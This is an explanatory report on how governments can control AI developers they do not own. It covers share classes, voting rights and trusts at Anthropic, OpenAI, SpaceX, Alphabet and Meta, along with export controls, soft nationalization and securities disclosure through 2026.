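# Ownership of AI developers and government control of dual-use technology

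## What does it mean for a state to control a technology it does not own?

Governments have long tried to control technologies with both civilian and military uses, but how much of the technology they own has varied widely. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the US government ownership of all the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and control over its production and use. In 2026 the government owned none of the leading American AI models. They belonged to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose owners included founders, employees, cloud providers and investment funds, some of them foreign. Fortune reported that Anthropic had also sold shares to the public on the Nasdaq by late November.

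The government still had considerable power over AI developers in 2026, even though it owned no shares in them. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep its most advanced models, including one named Fable 5, out of the hands of foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended access to them. Days later OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government had lifted its curbs on Anthropic by early July, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. The government did not need to own even nuclear material to control it. Congress gave up the government's title to the material in 1964, according to a statutory note reproduced by CustomsMobile, but kept the licensing rules.

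Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The American export-control statute, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, defines the military side broadly, so an item is dual-use if it has civilian applications and can also be used in warfare, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The test is what the item can do, regardless of who made it or why. In 1954, the U.S. Congress had already described atomic energy as having uses for "peaceful as well as military purposes".

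AI models fit the definition of dual-use technology unusually well. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected companies responsible for critical software so they could find and repair flaws. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, press reports in June 2026 said the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, was using the same model to look for flaws in Chinese networks. A government can own plutonium and leave the rest of the electricity business to private firms, but an AI model has no comparable ingredient to own separately, because the civilian product and the military capability are the same file.

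### Four powers over a company

A government may want to know what a company has, to stop a release or a sale, to compel work, or to choose who runs the company. It may have one of these kinds of control without having the others.

A state first needs to know about a model, since officials who learn of it only after its launch have little left to decide. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results and large computing clusters. The 1950 law lets the president prioritise defence orders and demand information from industry. The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. The Statesman's *Why the US government could soon own stock* describes an executive order that asks developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release. According to the Cairo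 Review, the early access period is 30 days and the order rejects any licensing regime. Developers may therefore decline in principle, but several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access anyway.

To stop a release, a state restricts the company, which keeps its product and staff but may not supply certain customers. The order on Fable 5 worked this way, as do export controls, which require a licence before goods, software or technical knowledge may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. This power is comparatively easy to use because the company only has to refrain from supplying those customers. However, the state must act before the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

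Compelling a company to do work is harder. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful use" of its Claude models, and Anthropic refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Platformer reported that officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to comply. Their alternative threat was to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a classification usually applied to firms tied to hostile foreign governments. Platformer thought the two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was indispensable and the second that it was too dangerous to buy. The government chose the label. Compulsion would have left it dependent on the skill and goodwill of engineers who were free to resign.

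Choosing who runs a company gives a state more control than any single order, because a chief executive decides the many questions that no order anticipates. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public acquire some of this power. According to The Statesman, his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and board seats.

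A government can use its lawmaking power to demand information from a company, block a sale or place a compulsory order, whoever the shareholders are. It can also press for much the same things if it is a large customer. But the right to appoint a company's leaders ordinarily comes with shares.

### How shares, votes and money come apart

A company is a legal person separate from its investors, and it owns the models, the computers and the contracts. Investors own shares, which carry voting and economic rights. Voting rights give the holder a say in choosing directors and deciding certain proposals. Economic rights give a claim on the profits, and on the proceeds if somebody buys the company. The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Even a shareholder with most of the votes cannot take a copy of a model or order an engineer to change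 it. To get a model changed, the shareholder has to elect new directors, the directors have to instruct or replace the chief executive, and the chief executive then gives the order.

In a company with 100 shares, a founder might hold 10 and outside investors 90. If every share carries one vote and an equal claim on profits, the founder has 10% of the votes and receives $100 of every $1,000 in profit the company pays out. The investors receive the other $900 and, if they agree among themselves, can fill every seat on the board.

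If each of the founder's shares carried ten votes and nothing else changed, the founder would cast 100 votes and the investors 90. The founder would have about 53% of the votes but still receive only $100 of the $1,000. This is a multi-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. A government that bought out all the investors would collect 90% of the profits but lose every ordinary vote whenever the founder opposed it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, illustrates a plan for owning artificial general intelligence using share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If one of our company's 100 shares carried 1,000 votes and the rest carried one each, that share would outvote the others by 1,000 to 99.

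A party can even control a company without a financial stake in it. Suppose the company issues one more share, which carries no claim on profits but lets its holder appoint four of seven directors. The Information reported that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of advisers who are neither employees nor investors, can elect most of Anthropic's board through Class T shares that have no economic value. A golden share gives a government this kind of control, usually through a veto or a right to appoint directors.

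A state can also have a financial stake in a company but little control over it. In July 2026 OpenAI was considering giving the US government 5% of the company, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the conversations as very preliminary. In the imaginary company, a 5% stake is five shares and, at one vote each, five votes out of 100. Axios noted that the stake would also affect the government, which would have a financial interest of its own when it weighed whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed such a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

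Votes determine who sits on the board, but the law also shapes which goals directors must pursue. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Bostrom observes that ordinary American boards already have considerable freedom to sacrifice profit, and that this form gives them more. That freedom doesn't give a government any authority over the company. If anything, a board with a public purpose has a lawful reason to turn down a profitable military contract, which could make the company harder for a government to direct.

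All these rights are formal, and OpenAI's history shows that they may give their holders little control in a crisis. In November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company used their legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and the board reversed its decision. Employees could also threaten to leave if a state bought or seized a majority of the votes.

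### Between regulation and state ownership

Nationalization means state ownership of a company. Many measures lie between that and ordinary regulation. *Soft Nationalization*, a post by Cheng and a co-author (2024), uses its title term for the gradual use of such measures to increase state control while ownership stays private. The term has no settled meaning. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies "soft" to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and "hard" to outright government ownership. Cheng's usage is broader and covers many tools besides minority stakes.

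Private American companies lead AI development, and Cheng argues that their systems will become important to national security, for example through cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Because American governments treat military and technological superiority as a top priority, Cheng expects them to tighten control over the companies step by step, but to stop short of taking them over. A takeover would remove the competition that officials credit for the American lead. It would also require separating AI laboratories from firms such as Microsoft and Google, which were each worth more than a trillion dollars in 2024 and whose other businesses depend on the laboratories. And officials could probably meet their security aims without a takeover.

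Cheng lists dozens of possible measures. Arranged roughly by how far they reach into the company, a selection looks like this:

| Measure | What the government gains | Precedent that Cheng names |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and resident officials | Early knowledge of models and projects | Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors |
| Approval of important customers | Power to stop a sale | Arms-export licensing |
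| Licences to develop AI | Power to stop a project | Food and Drug Administration approvals |
| Joint management committee | A say in daily operations | War Industries Board, First World War |
| Appointment of directors or executives | Choice of who runs the company | Mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Minority stake of perhaps 10–25% | Some votes and some profit | None |
| Majority of votes | Effective control, with private investors still present | General Motors, 2009 |
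| Full purchase | Ownership and control | Conrail, a railway, 1976 |

The forms of state control that most resemble ownership are not always the strongest. A licensing rule lets officials halt a project, while a 10% stake in a company whose founder holds the supervoting shares gives the state dividends but too few votes to overrule the founder.

The Cairo Review describes a similar escalation in three stages. The first is visibility, through reporting and model evaluations. The second is conditional permission, in which the government has a say over certain deployments and the release of weights. The third is operational integration, which involves classified development work, priority access and government-allocated computing capacity. Seizure would come only if these failed or a crisis intervened. By June 2026 the magazine considered soft nationalization to be under way and described the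 issue in dispute as "no longer ownership but authority".

The events of 2026 fit Cheng's forecast, but this is weak evidence for it, because almost any new rule for AI companies counts as a further step and only a sudden takeover or a general retreat by the state would clearly refute it. The prediction that governments will stop short of ownership is riskier. It relies on obstacles such as price, lawsuits and lost innovation, which matter a lot to a moderately worried government. A government convinced that one company was about to build a system that could decide a war might accept all of them. Cheng could answer that even such a government would want particular kinds of control, over weapons, cyber operations and access by rivals, and could get them without owning shares.

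Some writers still want the government to own AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for nationalization only if the companies fail to win over investors. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, sets no such condition and compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction.

### Does ownership stand in the state's way?

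Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that states always take control of dual-use technologies that alter their power, and that private ownership changes only how they do it. Nuclear technology began inside the government. Telecommunications companies built their networks privately, and the state later required access to them for national security. The internet grew out of Pentagon-funded research, and the government now runs classified networks separate from the public one. Grogan considers the blacklisting of Anthropic part of the same pattern.

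Military contractors build their own systems on top of a model, so a developer that can change its terms or withdraw its service puts all of those systems at risk. The state will therefore insist on usage rights that no vendor can revoke. Grogan thinks open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, meet that demand best. OpenAI released two in August 2025. An agency can run and retrain these models on its own isolated machines without owning shares in OpenAI or getting its consent.

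Grogan writes that the state's authority extends to "national security applications", which is a narrow claim. A government satisfies it by obtaining a model for its military and intelligence agencies, even if the developer sells whatever it likes to everyone else. Restricting a technology also requires a say over what the public and foreigners may have, and cryptography is an awkward case for the view that states have this broader control. Grogan concedes that the government failed in practice to restrict encryption once the software had spread, but maintains that it had first established a principle of state access. If that failure still counts as support for the pattern of state control, it is hard to see what would count against it.

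A court ruling has since complicated the Anthropic example too. In March 2026, Grogan expected the underlying conflict to continue even if a judge cancelled the blacklisting on procedural grounds. On 27 August a judge ordered the Pentagon to rescind it on more serious grounds. According to The Information, the judge condemned the blacklisting as illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the administration. The Pentagon can presumably still buy models from other companies, but it has less freedom to punish a supplier for objecting in public.

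The rival view is that wide, international ownership makes a company hard to command, because seizing it would harm investors at home and abroad who have the means to resist. Bostrom builds on that reasoning, but grants that the host government could still block products it considered unsafe. Bostrom and Grogan therefore agree that a state can stop a release. They disagree about whether it can also force a company to do work, or replace its leaders, when the owners are numerous, rich and partly foreign. Grogan expects the state to prevail whoever the owners are, while Bostrom expects such owners to make the attempt harder.

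## Who owns the leading AI developers, and who holds the votes?

Five companies build most of the leading American AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. By December 2026, all of them except OpenAI had publicly traded shares. All five separate voting rights from economic rights to some degree, so a list of the largest owners is a poor guide to who controls each company.

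| Company | Main owners | Who holds the votes | Listing | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, seven co-founders about 9% together, other investors and employees | The founders' Class F share has 50.1% of the general vote | Nasdaq, since November 2026 | A trust elects four of seven directors, the general vote three |
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27% (October 2025), OpenAI's nonprofit 26%, employees and other investors | The nonprofit, when it comes to choosing directors | Private | The nonprofit |
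| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk and outside investors | Musk has supervoting shares | Public, since June 2026 | Shareholders, with extra votes for Musk |
| Alphabet | Mostly public investors | The founders, through ten-vote shares | Public | Shareholders, with the founders in the majority |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg 13%, mostly public investors otherwise | Zuckerberg has 61% | Public | Shareholders, but Zuckerberg can decide alone |

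### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, in November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It was the largest IPO in history, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 but fell to $88.91 by the end of the second day.

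A US company sets out its finances, governance and risks before an IPO in a registration document called Form S-1. Anthropic's described five classes of share, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, called an "alphabet soup":

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A shares |
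| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects most of the board |
| E | Employees | No | Only on certain protections in the governance structure |

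The general vote covers almost everything that shareholders decide and elects three of the seven directors. The founders win it whenever they agree, and Anthropic cannot dilute their 50.1% by issuing more stock. The trust elects the other four directors through its Class T share, outside the general vote. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote. They cover different decisions, and some decisions need both. A merger, for example, would ordinarily need approval from the board and then the shareholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders could block it.

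Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a buyer of a tenth of them, such as a government fund, would get 4.99%. A buyer could get the full 49.9% only if the founders sold their Class A shares, about 240 million each. Buying the Class N shares as well would not raise that limit, because they convert to Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, and the Class A total stays at 49.9%. A government could pay for the entire company, about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, and still lose every general vote by 50.1% to 49.9%.

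The buyer would have more influence if the founders disagreed. When a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If one buyer held all of Class A, the founders' 50.1% would therefore go the same way as the buyer's votes. The buyer would then control the entire general vote, which fills only three of the seven board seats.

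The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. At the IPO price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion and made up roughly 1.3% of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote.

The founders' control of Anthropic's general vote depends on enough of them staying. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full weight, so if only three founders were left, any two of them could decide the general vote. After it disappears, the Class A holders decide that vote, while the trust keeps its own share, which has no expiry date. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report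 from Reuters. Companies once favoured that arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers. Someone who bought every ordinary share then might need up to three annual elections to fill the seats open to shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue its directors. Anthropic said it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 for this reason. It expected AI to affect many people who had no contract with the company and no way to bargain with it, and it wanted a shareholder with no money at stake to choose directors who would consider those people. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the trust could at first elect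 one of five directors and would later elect a majority. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of seven since February 2026, though one of the four seats carries an additional approval requirement.

The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic went public. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank and a former adviser to Senator John McCain; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Only Shah remains of the five who started in 2023, and no outside shareholder had a vote on the replacements.

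Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can elect and remove directors, and they receive advance notice of some important actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model among these actions as of early October 2026. The notice would give the trust time to act through its directors if a government or anyone else had arranged to take a copy of the model.

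The trust has the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors, but it did not have a majority on the board when loops wrote in October. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty. The trust had elected three of the six sitting directors: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Shareholders had elected the other three, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei had the deciding vote if the two groups opposed each other.

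The founders also have a formal link to the trust through Daniela Amodei, who sits on the board's nominating committee. Trustees must notify that committee of new appointments. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on nominating committees, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board.

It is harder to establish how easily the other shareholders could override the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would rise as those powers grew. According to loops, the company's charter in October 2026 contained no such override. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After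 the company filed its S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust can act against the founders only while enough employees accept it.

Anthropic also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, even if a government obtained the share and with it the power to choose most of them.

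### OpenAI's nonprofit and its delayed listing

A nonprofit owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its entire board, according to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026). Microsoft owned slightly more, roughly 27%, when the two companies announced OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, but its stake does not let it appoint the board. OpenAI has sold more shares since then, which usually reduces existing holders' percentages.

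Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit owns 26% of OpenAI. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to ArcaMax, which makes the nonprofit's stake worth about $222 billion. A government order that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the nonprofit about $22 billion. The nonprofit's directors also have a public mission to consider, but officials who threaten OpenAI's business also threaten the nonprofit's assets. Officials have no equivalent threat to make against Anthropic's trustees.

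OpenAI has been preparing an IPO but has not committed to a date. It reportedly hired Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and in June 2026 it confidentially filed a draft S-1, saying that a listing "may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A confidential filing lets the regulator begin its review before the public sees the terms. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) still described the listing as potential and reported that OpenAI had lowered the valuation it sought from private investors to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI could keep the nonprofit's powers unchanged, or it could follow Anthropic and add special voting stock for its leaders.

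### Founders in control at SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

SpaceX went public in June 2026. It raised $75 billion, or $86.25 billion with the extra shares its banks had the option to buy, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind. It was the record IPO until Anthropic's five months later. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is part of SpaceX, so anyone who wants a share of xAI has to buy into the rocket and satellite business too. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that SpaceX gave Musk supervoting shares before the listing.

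Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock but has 61% of the votes, according to Porcaro. Meta's founder shares carry ten votes each. If 13 of every 100 shares carry ten votes and the other 87 carry one, the 13 carry 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%, which is close to the reported 61%.

By the same arithmetic, a founder with ten votes per share keeps a majority only while holding more than one share in eleven, about 9% of the company. Zuckerberg would lose control if he sold or gave away enough stock. Anthropic's founders face no such minimum, because their votes come from a separate share and don't depend on how much stock they own.

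Alphabet has three classes of shares, all with the same claim on profits. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares, held by the founders and other company leaders, carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. This arrangement has long given Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, a little over half the votes between them. Class C shares trade at only a slight discount to Class A, so public investors apparently pay little extra for votes in a company where two people can outvote them.

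Such structures have become common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Across all industries, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. A government trying to buy influence on the stock market is therefore likely to meet the same obstacle at the next AI company to list.

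### Shareholders that also supply the computers

Amazon and Google are two of the largest outside shareholders in Anthropic, and they sell it much of the computing power it needs to train and run its models. At the IPO price, Amazon's 14.6% stake was worth about $219 billion and Google's 13.4% stake about $201 billion. Both hold Class N shares, so neither stake counts in an election of directors. Google's contract also caps its stake at 15%, according to Nolan (2026). Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models.

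These companies profit as shareholders when Anthropic does well, but as suppliers they also have rights that their shares don't carry. Zinner says the main ones come from contracts that determine when Anthropic may draw promised financing, which delivery milestones release a payment, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. AMD, a chipmaker, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as its chip deliveries reached set milestones. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money towards the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of stock in November.

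The IPO loosened some of these conditions by replacing part of the conditional promises with cash that Google and AMD can no longer withhold. Google had promised Anthropic another $20 billion. It bought about $10 billion of shares in the private sale, which reduced the outstanding promise to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase worked the same way.

Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. A supplier that delayed delivery could slow the training of a new model or leave customers without service. Zinner points out, however, that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Amazon in particular would damage its own $219 billion stake if it crippled Anthropic.

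Anthropic also buys computing capacity from several suppliers. A company statement on the website of GIC, Singapore's state investment fund, lists agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another five. SpaceX provides access to its Colossus data centres, which gives Musk some leverage over a competitor of xAI. The other contracts limit Amazon's leverage but don't remove it, because Amazon remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and moving a large training project would take time.

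Microsoft is in a similar position at OpenAI. When Microsoft's 27% stake was announced in October 2025, OpenAI also committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft already had influence in November 2023, when it could not elect OpenAI's directors but could offer jobs to nearly all of OpenAI's staff. It has since invested in Anthropic, and was one of the seven buyers in the private sale. It therefore has a financial interest in both companies but a vote on general matters at no more than one.

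A government could probably influence a developer more effectively through its supply contracts than through its shares. If officials could persuade or order a cloud company to withhold computing power, they would put pressure on the developer without replacing any of its directors. This works better for restricting a developer than for directing it, because losing computing power forces a company to stop some of its work but does not force it to take on new work.

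### Whom a government would have to persuade or replace

A government that wants a company to change its conduct usually starts with the chief executive. Boards and shareholders become important if the chief executive refuses.

Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and can outvote all the other shareholders combined, so officials must either persuade him or rely on their legal powers. Musk likewise runs SpaceX and holds its supervoting stock. The government has some bargaining power as a major customer for SpaceX's rocket launches, but SpaceX has some too because the government depends on those launches. At Alphabet, the founders, Page and Brin, could elect directors who would replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Neither founder has a majority of the votes alone, so a government would probably have to convince both.

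OpenAI's nonprofit can replace the company's directors, who can dismiss Sam Altman. But staff revolted when the board dismissed him in 2023, so a government that won over the nonprofit would also have to consider whether the engineers would accept the change.

At Anthropic, the formal route is through the trust. With one position vacant, three of the four trustees would make a majority, and they would have to replace enough directors to get a board willing to overrule Dario Amodei. Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs have all advised or served in government, so they would at least listen to officials. But the trustees own no stake that the government could threaten, and they must use their powers for the trust's stated purpose, so officials would have to convince them that the change served humanity's long-term benefit. The founders and employees might then overrule the trustees.

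Persuading the founders would be quicker, since they include the chief executive and the president and control the election of three directors. They could change the company's conduct at once if the trust's directors did not object. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the stock but elect no directors, so they could help a government only as suppliers.

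## What changes when an AI developer sells shares to the public?

Anthropic's founders and the trust still choose its directors after the IPO, but the company now has to publish far more, holds much more cash, and has thousands of small investors who lose money when the government damages its business. Some of these changes help officials, and others hurt them.

### What a listed company has to publish

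A company that wants to list in the United States must disclose its accounts, its main contracts and its own view of its risks in a Form S-1, whereas a private company can keep these to itself. It must publish the form and every confidential draft at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares to investors, according to AllMind. Anthropic published its form on 26 October 2026 and began marketing in the week of 10 November. Once listed, a company must also publish audited accounts every year, unaudited accounts during the year, and a short report, usually within four business days, when a director leaves or certain other important events occur.

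Officials can read all this too, and they have some reason to trust it. Investors who buy in an IPO can sue the company over a serious misstatement in the S-1 even if nobody meant to mislead them, so companies would rather warn too much than too little. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risk factors fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages and include the possibility that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

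Many of the warnings concerned the government. Anthropic told investors that its public positions had drawn criticism from influential politicians, and that it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company still expected to continue its political advocacy. Anthropic also listed its open disputes with the federal government, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the court case over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. That case became harder to predict when a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, after a district judge had largely sided with Anthropic in August. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

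Nolan lists nationalization among the political risks. Porcaro thought the filing might omit a more specific danger, that the government could seize the company at a steep discount.

Such warnings are weak evidence that a company expects the events they describe, because they protect it from lawsuits. Companies routinely tell investors that policy changes could hurt them, and government contractors do so more than most, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out. Anthropic's warnings deserve more weight than usual because some described things that had already happened. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the president's February order that federal agencies stop using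 its models, and from the Pentagon's label.

Anthropic's filings also contained news about its research. Its safety policy sets a threshold for the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In the October S-1, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The 2 November version added that this had happened before and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, a line quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. American and Chinese officials could both read the news in a securities filing.

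They learned little beyond the conclusion. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined internal data at Anthropic's invitation, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence from METR's public report, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) observes that information about the technology and its dangers still comes mainly from the companies.

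Securities law is written for investors, so a developer would have to disclose a model's new ability to break into military networks only if it mattered to the value of the shares. Officials therefore learn a lot about a listed developer's finances and much less about its models. They can better learn what the models can do by testing them before release, as the Trump administration's voluntary scheme allows.

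### Secret work in a public company

Public disclosure becomes a problem when a government wants a listed company to do secret work. The simplest case under US securities law is classified information. *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits companies from including in a prospectus any information that the government has classified under an executive order. The company must show the material to the responsible agency before filing, and it files a written statement from the agency in place of the classified information. In principle, an investor can then see that something is missing but not what it is. A parallel rule in the same code covers the reports that companies file after listing.

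Other exemptions cover bookkeeping and the reporting of cyberattacks. The Securities Exchange Act lets the head of a national-security agency, acting under presidential authority, excuse a company in writing from keeping accurate books on a particular secret matter. This written exemption lapses after a year unless the agency renews it. If hackers breach a listed company, the attorney general can delay the company's public report when publication would seriously endanger national security. In extraordinary cases, the delay can last up to 120 days.

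Secrecy and disclosure can still conflict, because the ban on filing covers only classified information. The executive order on classification lets the government classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls. An AI company's private research usually meets none of those conditions, however useful it would be to a foreign military. Officials could ask the company to leave such research out of its filings, and the company could often agree, since a listed company has no general duty to publish everything that might interest investors. But if an investor sued over the omission, the company could not defend itself by citing the rule about classified information.

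Secret work can also show up in the accounts. In July 2025 the American arms maker Lockheed Martin reported $1.6 billion of losses on several programmes, including $950 million on a classified aeronautics project that it could not describe to investors. Its shares fell about 11% that day.

Listing also makes it harder for a government to restrict or pressure a company out of public view, though officials can still issue orders. On 9 April 2025 US officials told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April, along with an expected charge of up to $5.5 billion. A private company could have kept the requirement secret.

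### Could shareholders sue the board?

Suppose the board of an ordinary AI company turns down a $10 billion military contract, and a shareholder sues. If the company is incorporated in Delaware, as Anthropic and many other large American companies are, the shareholder has to overcome the business judgment rule, under which the court presumes that the directors acted honestly, on adequate information and in what they believed to be the company's interest. The court does not ask whether it would have made the same choice. The shareholder would need to show, for example, that directors had a personal conflict of interest or decided with almost no information. The board could defend its refusal by arguing that engineers would otherwise resign or foreign customers would leave.

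A dispute at Disney came close to this situation. In 2022 the company publicly opposed a Florida law that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity, and the state legislature responded by moving to dissolve the special tax district around Disney's theme parks. A shareholder demanded internal records to investigate whether the directors had breached their duties by provoking the state. In 2023 Delaware's Court of Chancery refused the demand. It treated speaking out as a business decision and held that directors could consider employees' concerns.

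Boards have even stronger legal protection when they accept a restriction that the law requires. Directors of Delaware companies breach their duties if they knowingly make the company break the law, even if breaking it is profitable. Shareholders would therefore have a better case against a board that defied a valid export order than against one that obeyed it. The board could still challenge the order in court. The business judgment rule again covers a board's decision to comply with an informal request, such as the one that led OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Directors can reasonably decide that the government's goodwill is worth some lost revenue.

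Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware's statute protects such a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Directors would almost certainly meet that test if they refused to build autonomous weapons, or if they accepted a military contract because they believed it would protect democracies.

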